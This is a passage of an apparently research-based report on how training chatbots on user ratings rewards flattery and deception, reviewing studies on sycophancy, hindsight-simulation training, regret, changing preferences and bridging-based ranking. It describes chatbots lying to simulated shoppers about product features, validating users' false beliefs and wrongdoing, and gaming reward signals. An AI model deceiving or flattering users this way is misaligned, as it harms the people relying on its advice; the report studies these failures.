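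The overall preference for agreement was modest. People in the first two collections chose the more agreeable answer 59 per cent of the time when ties are excluded. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was often right. On correct factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both collections.

Mistaken moral claims are a better test, and the three collections differ sharply on them. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured the more validating answer, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less validating one. The collections also differ in their requests and in the models that wrote the answers, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the people choosing. Still, it suggests that a developer can reduce the bias towards flattery by changing whom it asks and how. A company that simply collects votes from its own users may get the strongest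 bias.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured these preferences but did not train a model on them. A modest average can mislead because, in the earlier example of choosing the best of N answers, the result depended on which answers scored highest, not on which did slightly better on average. Reward models can also add their own mistakes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines five features that these models tend to overrate, including excessive agreement, length and vagueness. Across all five, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4 per cent of evaluations. More ratings could correct those mistakes, but they would not remove the majority's own taste for flattery.

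### Bad advice that people rate highly

Experiments show how poorly high ratings of personal advice can reflect its results. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 chat models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the writer described a conflict and readers had decided the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

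The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of one of these posts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards they all answered questions, mostly on seven-point scales. The table gives the effect of approval compared with disapproval:

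| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

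Participants favoured the sycophantic reply on every question that a developer might plausibly use as a reward. But after reading it, they were less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read approving ones. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed these judgements, although people trusted the reply less when they were told.

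More careful questions didn't help much either. The moral trust score combined six ratings, including whether the chatbot was truthful and had integrity. A developer might add such questions to discourage flattery, but the sycophantic chatbot got the higher combined score. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same research, participants were about as likely to call the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair as the other one.

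The researchers told one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever had happened. This is an important weakness because some participants had presumably behaved well, and for them the approving chatbot was the accurate one. The imagined conflicts are cleaner evidence because readers had already judged the writer to be wrong. The effects on judgement were also larger there. None of the experiments had a neutral version, and the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

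### How much flattery do people want?

People's liking for sycophancy looks more limited when researchers include an ordinary chatbot for comparison. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made choices about matters such as investments, charity and public policy, some of them after consulting a chatbot. The standard chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. People rated a more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable. They may also have been less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that was weaker.

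The standard chatbot also brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with having no chatbot. Its slanted advice still included points they hadn't considered. So sycophancy doesn't necessarily make people's decisions worse, at least in tasks less personal than a quarrel with a friend.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary one, two sycophantic ones and an "objective" one that put accuracy first while staying respectful. When a simulated user pressed for wrong answers to factual questions, the objective version was accurate 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 59.6 per cent and the most sycophantic one 8.7 per cent. About 400 people then used the versions, half to discuss policy and half to get feedback on emails they had written. These participants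 found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one.

In an international survey cited by Naveed and Fain, people named truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. They may well mean it, but a chatbot that acts on that wish by disagreeing with them is less pleasant to use, and their satisfaction ratings reflect that.

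These results suggest that people rate a chatbot lower when it agrees with them less than they are used to, but little or no higher when it agrees more. If so, training on satisfaction ratings might not make an ordinary model steadily more flattering. But it could undo a developer's work to make a model more candid, by rewarding each step back towards the usual level of agreement. And even if the average user doesn't reward extra flattery, a model could single out the few who want it, as models did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

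The wording of the survey question matters here too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6 per cent of the time. People who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. A developer who asked "Which advice was most useful?" might therefore reward flattery less than one who asked "Which would you rather talk to?" This would be worth testing, although Cheng's participants rated flattering replies higher for quality.

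### When the chatbot influences the answer

During a conversation, a chatbot can change someone's mind about the thing they are going to judge. By the time Cheng's participants rated the live chatbot, the approving version had made its users more certain that they were in the right, so they naturally thought it had given good advice. Asking them to reflect harder at that point might only lead them to defend the same view more thoughtfully.

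A chatbot that could choose when to ask for feedback could also get better ratings by asking "Did that help?" just after agreeing with someone and not after correcting them. A developer can prevent this by having separate software pick conversations at random and ask the question on its own screen, as platforms do with posts. The chatbot could still influence the answer through what it said in the conversation.

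Someone who wasn't in the conversation is harder to win over. The Reddit readers who decided that a writer was in the wrong had no stake in the conflict and hadn't spent eight rounds hearing that the writer was right. Outside annotators could play the same role. But developers often tell annotators to judge an answer as if they were the user, as in HH-RLHF, and Cheng's first two experiments suggest that this makes them less independent. The participants only imagined that they had done something wrong, but still preferred the reply that excused it.

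Memory makes it easier for a model to tailor its answers to each user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a test question and found that, with no further training, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. If a developer also rewarded the model for each user's approval, the model could use the profile to decide which users to agree with and on which topics.

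### Training on values and wellbeing

Instead of asking people which answer they prefer, a developer could reward answers that show a particular value, such as empathy or honesty. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried this with an AI judge in place of human survey answers. They picked 20 attractive-sounding values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, including supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote two sets of grading instructions, one favouring the value and one favouring its opposite. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model for 1,000 steps, with the judge's scores as the reward.

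The researchers' request to Opus didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the resulting instructions encouraged it without using the word. For the value of social harmony, the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". On separate test questions, models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites and 37.9 per cent for those trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the values and their opposites was in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing, from 1.1 points after 250 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

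That effect is small, even though the values were selected to produce one, and 20 values picked at random had mixed effects. The experiment still shows that a value isn't a safe reward just because everyone approves of it. Somebody has to turn "supportive" into instructions for a judge or a survey question, and a model in training will respond to that wording rather than to what people meant by the word.

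*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every provider offer an optional mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether they wanted the model to carry out tasks, think things through with them or challenge them, and could always overrule it. The reward would include later outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. The paper does not train such a model.

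Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that such outcomes arrive late and that it is hard to tell which answers produced them. Return visits have the same problem, but wellbeing depends far more on a person's job, health and family than on anything a chatbot wrote. A developer might have very little signal to train on, since in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, even making a chatbot relationship-seeking rather than distant had no measurable effect on wellbeing.

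## Does judging an answer after its consequences remove the reward for misleading people?

Many chatbot answers have consequences that are narrower than a change in wellbeing and easier to check. Someone who buys a television on a chatbot's advice soon finds out whether it has the promised features, so they can judge the advice better a week later than at the checkout. A developer could wait for that later judgment, or simulate it, and use it as the reward. A rating given after the rater has seen the real or simulated consequences is called a hindsight rating.

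### Two meanings of regret

People who give a low hindsight rating often regret what they did. In learning theory, the mathematical study of how software learns from experience, regret means something else:

regret = reward from the best available choice − reward from the choice made.

If the best film in a catalogue would have given a viewer 9 points of enjoyment, and the recommended one gave 6, the regret is 3. The viewer may still feel content because they have never heard of the better film. People can also feel regret about a sensible decision that had an unlucky result.

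Researchers can ask people about the regret they feel. To calculate regret as the difference in value between the best option and the one chosen, they need to know what every option was worth, which is usually possible only in a simulation.

### What people regret watching

Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* describes an early attempt to record the regret people felt. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built an extension that let volunteers report YouTube videos they regretted watching and decide for themselves what counted as a regret. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 people sent in 3,362 reports.

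Recommended videos made up 71 per cent of the reports and were 40 per cent more likely to be regretted than videos people had searched for. The reported videos were also more popular, gaining a median of 5,794 views a day, compared with 3,312 for other videos the volunteers watched.

Volunteers in countries where English is the main language reported 11 of every 10,000 videos they watched, and those elsewhere reported 17.5. At the lower rate, someone who watches ten videos a day would report one about every three months. These rates are hard to generalise from, because the volunteers had joined a campaign critical of YouTube, and more than 95 per cent of the 37,380 people who installed the extension never reported anything. Mozilla notes that some regrets emerge only after weeks or months of recommendations, when there may be no single video to report.

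The reports went to Mozilla and did not feed into YouTube's ranking. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, a later audit with 22,722 volunteers, describes YouTube's own controls over recommendations as ineffective.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes using regret to check whether platforms serve their users. Each platform would choose its own way of serving users' considered, long-term preferences, such as settings, surveys or predictions of survey answers. Outside surveys would then ask users whether they regretted their time on the platform or had lost self-control. If a meaningful number said yes, the platform's design would be failing its users.

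Under this proposal, a platform couldn't choose survey wording that makes its own ranking look good. But the proposal sets no threshold for how many regretful users would be too many, and people often regret how they spent their time even when no algorithm was involved. Comparing platforms, or groups of users randomly given different rankings, would make the numbers easier to interpret. Even then, the survey would measure regret about a whole platform, while a developer training a chatbot needs to know which answers people came to regret.

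### How hindsight training works

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, got this information by simulating the consequences of each answer. Their method is called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. In its main test, a chatbot helps customers of an online shop:

1. The chatbot talks to a simulated customer, played by another language model. The chatbot can see a table of each product's features, but the customer can't.
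2. The customer buys one of three products or leaves without buying.
3. A language model acting as a simulator of the world works out what happens next, such as whether the product does what the customer needed.
4. The customer, who now knows the result, compares the shop's service with another shop's and picks the better one.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices.

For comparison, they trained other copies of the chatbot on choices that customers made without step 3, as in ordinary training on human feedback.

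Without step 3, customers have to guess how things will turn out. Liang and colleagues call the value they expect the foresight value. In slightly simplified notation:

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here s is the true state of the world, such as whether a television has an 8K screen, and z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U is how well things go for the customer, given what they want and do. The first line uses the customer's probabilities, b, and the second uses the simulator's, P, which are based on its own information, w.

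The customer's state of mind affects U in both lines, because what the chatbot says influences what the customer buys. In the first line, the customer's state of mind also sets the probabilities, so a chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making the customer more optimistic. It can't inflate the hindsight value this way as long as w doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, which a developer can ensure by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

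The simulator may still be wrong, but the chatbot can't mislead it into errors that raise the chatbot's reward. This is the method's main attraction, because even a mediocre simulator removes one reward for lying. The chatbot could still exploit existing errors in the simulator, for example by learning to steer customers towards a brand the simulator overrates.

### Choosing a television

In one of the researchers' examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. The researchers score the outcome as 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product lacks the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

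| Option | Price | 8K resolution? | Score if bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 ÷ 1,860 = 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| C | $1,438 | Yes | 1 |

The score for B counts an unspecified feature as missing. A chatbot trained on immediate choices correctly told the customer that A and C had 8K resolution. It then recommended B as the cheapest television with 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

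To see why the lie pays, suppose an 8K television is worth $2,000 to this customer and a lesser one $600. An honest chatbot recommends C, which leaves the customer 2,000 − 1,438 = $562 better off. A customer who fully believes the lie about B expects to be 2,000 − 1,010 = $990 better off, and so gives the lying chatbot a higher rating. If the customer believes the claim with probability p, the expected gain is

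2,000p + 600(1 − p) − 1,010 = 1,400p − 410,

which is more than $562 whenever p is above 0.69. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings therefore does better by lying to anyone who is at least 70 per cent convinced.

Once the television arrives, p no longer matters. The customer has lost $410, and the honest recommendation wins by $972.

### Results in simulation and with people

The researchers trained two small Llama models, using a larger one as both customer and simulator. They collected 10,000 training comparisons in each of three settings: the shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The table shows results for Llama 2 in the shop. Ratings run from −1 to 1, and true utility is the average score under the rule above.

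| How the researchers trained the chatbot | Customer rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on immediate choices | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Directly on hindsight choices | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning, immediate choices | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning, hindsight choices | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning, hindsight choices, smaller simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A company that chose by ratings alone would have picked one of the two chatbots that left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Reinforcement learning on immediate choices did the most damage. The chatbot keeps writing new answers during this kind of training, so it has more chances to find ones that please customers without helping them.

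Hindsight training turned a large loss into a small gain, even when the chatbot's own model served as the simulator. A utility of 0.18 is still not much better than buying nothing. The pattern was the same for restaurants and courses, where training on immediate choices raised satisfaction but lowered true utility.

Some of the honesty carried over to other subjects. On a set of tests for made-up facts, a Llama 3 model's average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training in the shop, and fell to 0.43 after ordinary training. Hindsight training apparently did little to reduce flattery, since a measure of how much the model's answers shifted with the user's stated preferences fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

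Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 with 200 people. Each person received a list of product requirements, such as 8K resolution, and chose from preset questions to ask one of the chatbots. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

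| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots would have scored about equally on a satisfaction survey at the end of the chat. Among people who used the ordinary chatbot, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with how well the purchase turned out. This is one of the few experiments in which researchers trained a generative model on a signal meant to resist manipulation and then measured the result independently with real people, and the signal passed that test.

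### What shopping leaves out

The experiment suits the method unusually well. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and a screen showed buyers the answer straight away. People who get advice on whether to leave a partner can't check it this way. The researchers also assigned participants their requirements, so nobody had to work out what they wanted, and nobody spent their own money on a television.

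The simulated customers were realistic enough for this task. In all ten scenarios, the model chose the same one of two shops as the majority of 30 people. But ten is a small sample, and a model that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 18 attempts.

Many consequences also take much longer to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings come closer to the ideal as the simulated future gets longer. If each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, an evaluator who stops after N steps can miss up to

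γ^(N+1)

of the total value at stake. Suppose each day counts 1 per cent less than the day before, so that γ is 0.99. After 30 days, as much as 73 per cent of the value is still to come. That hardly matters for a missing feature, which shows up on day one, but it matters a great deal for advice about a degree or a mortgage.

A developer who simulates a longer future depends more on the simulator's accuracy. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports that some training can reduce that accuracy. The researchers started with a simulator whose estimates of a hazard were off by only 2.4 percentage points. They then trained it on a judge's choices of the more realistic of two described outcomes. Afterwards it gave 33 to 43 per cent of its probability to outcomes that never happened in the situation described. Training on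 actual outcomes kept that figure at or below 1.4 per cent. So a developer who wants to judge answers by their consequences needs records of real consequences to train the simulator.

### Harm that people don't notice

Liang and colleagues give an example of hindsight training going wrong. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both options had them, A for $950 and B for $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only A did. The customer bought A, found that the racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. The purchase scored 770 ÷ 950 = 0.81, which counts as regret in the learning-theory sense even though the customer could not feel any.

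The customer learned only about the dishwasher they bought, so the chatbot lost reward for making false claims about that product but not for keeping quiet about a better one. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained on filtered data similarly switched from lying about bookings to discouraging them.

For a developer, the regret that gets recorded is roughly

number of bad answers × share that people notice × share of those that they report.

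A chatbot can lower recorded regret by giving fewer bad answers or by giving bad answers that are harder to notice. Suppose one version gives 100 bad answers and people notice 80, while another gives 150 and people notice 60. If people report everything they notice, recorded regret falls by a quarter while the harm rises by half.

Evidence from real conversations suggests that a lot of harm goes unnoticed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to classify 1.5 million of its own conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower people by distorting their beliefs about reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions and actions that ought to reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300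 conversations (0.076 per cent).

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, exes and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another group of about 50, people had come to believe conspiracy theories and other falsehoods that Claude had validated. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them kept believing the falsehoods and expressed no regret.

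Users' ratings followed the same split. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, but above average when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief.

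Part of this contrast comes from the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign that an action went against a person's values. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative, since nothing in the definition required those people to be pleased. But the ratings cover whole conversations, come only from people who chose to give them, and can't show whether the same people would have preferred a more careful answer.

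Delaying the rating would help with the break-up texts, because someone whose ex has just blocked them will probably rate the draft lower than they did before sending it. But a developer who asked the users with false beliefs for ratings a month later would mostly get more praise. Training on those delayed ratings could teach a chatbot to stop writing break-up texts but keep confirming that the neighbours are spies. People can regret only the harm they notice, and someone who has accepted a false belief may interpret even its bad consequences as further proof.

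Judging a simulated outcome could in principle work better, because the evaluator doesn't have to be the user who believes the neighbours are spies. But the simulator would need evidence that they aren't. If it has only the user's account of them, it may predict a future in which the user was right.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected delayed ratings from real users. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, then asked again when a related email arrived, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Over two weeks, they rated 71 conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. With so few people, and only one of five measures reaching statistical significance, the drop could be due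 to chance. The researchers didn't train a model on the ratings.

The interviews are more revealing than the averages. One participant had relied on ChatGPT and confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, until a colleague explained that it had been repealed. Without that correction, the participant's second rating would have been as high as the first. Another participant became warier of the chatbot's constant encouragement because the surveys kept asking about it. Asking people to reconsider an answer may therefore help them notice some problems, but a developer would then be measuring the opinions of unusually alert users.

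### Does a reward model share users' tastes?

Developers don't usually train on thumbs-up ratings alone, and a reward model might be harder to manipulate than users are. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit replies that disempower the user, for instance by having the user ask the chatbot to settle a moral question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used best-of-N selection to see which replies the reward model scored highest.

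Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. The reward model's scores didn't show the strong preference for such replies that users' ratings suggest, but selecting by those scores didn't filter them out either. If 40 per cent of a chatbot's replies to such requests were disempowering, selection with this reward model would leave the figure at around 40 per cent.

The model that graded the replies was unreliable, which may have hidden an effect. It sometimes graded two replies with the same advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained with this grader as its reward would probably use such phrases constantly.

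### Judging by changed values

Even when people see all the consequences, they may judge them differently because the conversation has changed what they care about. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Each round of conspiracy content scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones.

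After three rounds, the total depends on who does the scoring:

| Whose judgement counts | Total for three rounds |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
| Bob as he is in each round | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 |

A hindsight rating uses the last row. Carroll and colleagues argue that this lets a system influence people without limit, because the only person who judges the influence is the one it has already changed. Bob knows what he watched and has no false expectations about it, so better information about the consequences wouldn't change his rating.

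The formulas for hindsight training avoid this problem by assuming that preferences stay fixed. Liang's shoppers did have fixed preferences, because the researchers had assigned them. A customer sent to buy an 8K television still needed one after the chat. In a real shop, a chatbot might persuade the customer that 4K is plenty. That could be good advice if the customer would never notice the difference, or it could be a way to clear old stock. Either way, the customer would be just as satisfied a month later.

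Judging by people's initial values instead could preserve values that are worth changing. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who begins using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial values will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. The same rule would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he had started out as one.

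The best reply that Carroll and colleagues find is to require agreement between all the people someone might become. A chatbot's way of behaving passes if

expected value of that behaviour ≥ expected value of doing nothing,

as judged by every set of values the person could end up with. From the behaviours that pass, the developer then picks one that can't be improved for any of these selves without making it worse for another. A language tutor would probably qualify, since the beginner wants to speak Spanish and the fluent speaker is glad to have learned. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails, because the original Bob objects.

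This rule allows people to change and prevents a system from winning approval by turning a user into someone who approves, but it is extremely cautious. In Bob's case, it permits only doing nothing. A chatbot following the rule also couldn't talk a committed conspiracy theorist out of the theory, because the believer would rather it didn't try. A developer would also need to know every set of values a user might reach, and would again lack a clear baseline for a chatbot.

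Carroll and colleagues don't think mathematics can settle which changes are acceptable. The numbers in Bob's example would also fit a man who resents being nagged to exercise and later loves running, and most people would feel differently about that story. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers will have to choose between helping only where every version of the person would agree and making contestable judgements about good and bad influence.

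A cruder version of the rule would be easier to try. Before a conversation about a major decision, a developer could ask the user what would count as a good result. Weeks later, the developer could ask how the decision had turned out by that standard and by the user's current one, and reward only advice that did well on both. This would catch a chatbot that had lowered the user's standards to suit its advice. It would also penalize advice that had rightly changed the user's mind about what to aim for.

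## How does ranking by agreement across divided groups work, and can it be gamed?

Bridging-based ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree. The test is similar to Carroll's strictest rule, but it looks for agreement between different people rather than between one person's earlier and later selves. Bridging might therefore correct the bias towards users' own side that remained when Twitter posts were ranked by stated preferences.

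*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to YourView, an Australian policy forum that adopted it in 2012. Its best-known use is in Community Notes, X's fact-checking system. Contributors write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note under the post only if people with different viewpoints found it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar systems, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). AI bots write half of X's notes, according to a headline in Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*.

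### Two ways to score agreement

The simpler method is max-min agreement. It sorts people into groups and scores each item by its lowest approval rate in any group:

score = min(approval in group 1, approval in group 2, …).

Whoever runs the ranking has to choose the groups. If there are many groups, one mistaken estimate for a small group can push an item far down the ranking even if everyone else likes it.

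Community Notes works out the division from the ratings themselves. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as

global mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The rater term reflects how generously a person usually rates. The viewpoints are positions on a single scale, and people who judge the same notes alike end up close together on it. The scale has no preset meaning, but in practice it mostly separates left from right. When a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The note term, which is the bridging score, is the approval that viewpoints and generosity don't explain. X typically requires it to exceed 0.40.

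Suppose 80 per cent of raters belong to a large camp with a viewpoint of +1, and 20 per cent to a small camp with a viewpoint of −1. Fix the global mean at 0.5 and assume that all raters are equally generous, so the rater term is 0. Everyone in the large camp approves of note A, and nobody in the small camp does. For the predictions to match, note A needs

0.5 + note term + viewpoint = 1 (large camp)

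0.5 + note term − viewpoint = 0 (small camp).

Adding the two lines gives a note term of 0, so the viewpoint is 0.5. In the model, note A's slant accounts for all of its popularity. Seventy per cent of each camp approves of note B, so both lines equal 0.7, the viewpoint is 0 and the note term is 0.2.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the large camp | 100% | 70% |
| Approval in the small camp | 0% | 70% |
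| Average approval | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Max-min agreement | 0 | 0.7 |
| Note term | 0 | 0.2 |

Note A would win a vote, but note B wins under both bridging methods.

In this example, the note term is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.5. The size of each camp makes no difference, so one person in the small camp has as much influence as four in the large one. The two methods can also disagree, because in the Community Notes formula high approval in one camp can make up for lower approval in the other. A note with 100 per cent approval in the large camp and 40 per cent in the small one would tie with note B on the note term, at 0.2, but lose on max-min agreement, where it would score 0.4 against note B's 0.7. X's full system adds other conditions, such as a minimum of four helpful ratings from each side.

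If only the large camp has rated note A, the first equation can't show whether the note is good or merely partisan. The software settles this with penalties that pull the note term and the viewpoint towards zero. In the settings that *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) took from X's published code, the penalty on the note term is five times as heavy as the penalty on the viewpoint. With many ratings, note A would get a note term of about 0.08 and a viewpoint of about 0.42, so even a million one-sided ratings wouldn't get it published.

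Neither method measures truth. The hope is that people with opposing biases will agree mainly when a note is accurate. But if both camps share a bias, such as a dislike of some company, a false claim that appeals to it can score very well.

### Evidence from feeds, comments and notes

Facebook studied the idea in 2020 for ranking comments. Cunningham and colleagues report that content that engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than content that engaged a uniform one, with more "affiliative, helpful, and respectful language". According to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people were also "much less likely" to report such comments for bullying, hate or inciting violence. Neither account includes figures, and subject matter may explain part of the difference. For example, comments about a friend's new puppy appeal to people of all politics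 and rarely involve bullying.

Milli, Thorburn and colleagues found some support for that suspicion in data on 70 million links shared on Facebook (*Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*). A simple form of bridging could raise the quality of the websites among the top-ranked links, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. A platform that looked only at quality might think bridging had improved its political news, without noticing that it was also showing less of it.

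Twitter's researchers reported in 2022 on Birdwatch, the fact-checking system now called Community Notes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people found the notes that bridging favoured more helpful, and those notes were better at correcting false information. Selvam and colleagues cite later studies in which Community Notes reduced the spread of misinformation and increased trust in fact-checking. This is the best evidence for bridging as a ranking signal, because the studies measured the notes' effects as well as people's ratings of them.

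Konya and colleagues used both bridging methods between April and July 2024 to look for common ground among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Participants wrote statements and voted on one another's, and a language model condensed the statements with the most agreement across groups into a short list. In the final vote, every statement won at least 84 per cent support on each side. That is impressive during a war, but peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for agreement, and the project had no comparison group.

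The largest field experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternatives to the platforms' own rankings. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the normal ranking or one of the alternatives, using a browser extension to change their feeds between September 2024 and February 2025. The main outcome was affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other one.

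| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
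| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that should appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from credible news sources of varied slant | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, equal to about two and a half years of its average growth. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge or support for political violence.

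Of the five rankings, only Diverse Approval ranked posts by agreement between the parties, and it used predicted ratings rather than ratings from actual Republicans and Democrats. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini predicted, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average member of each party would find a post. A post qualified if it scored at least 3 for both parties, and the software favoured posts whose lower score was highest, which is a form of max-min agreement. The researchers didn't systematically check the predictions. The estimated effect was a reduction in polarisation, but it could have been due to chance. Diverse Approval was also the only ranking that reduced time on X.

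The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that changing a feed can slightly reduce hostility than that agreement across parties is the right signal to use. It also changed only the participants' own feeds on desktop computers, so people writing posts had no reason to write differently. This means it couldn't test the main hope for bridging, which is that people will write with the other side in mind, or whether they would learn to game the ranking.

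### Notes that arrive late or never

Most notes never appear. Selvam and colleagues report that contributors had written 1.85 million notes by January 2025. X was showing 7.9 per cent of them and had rejected 4.0 per cent as unhelpful. The other 88.1 per cent needed more ratings.

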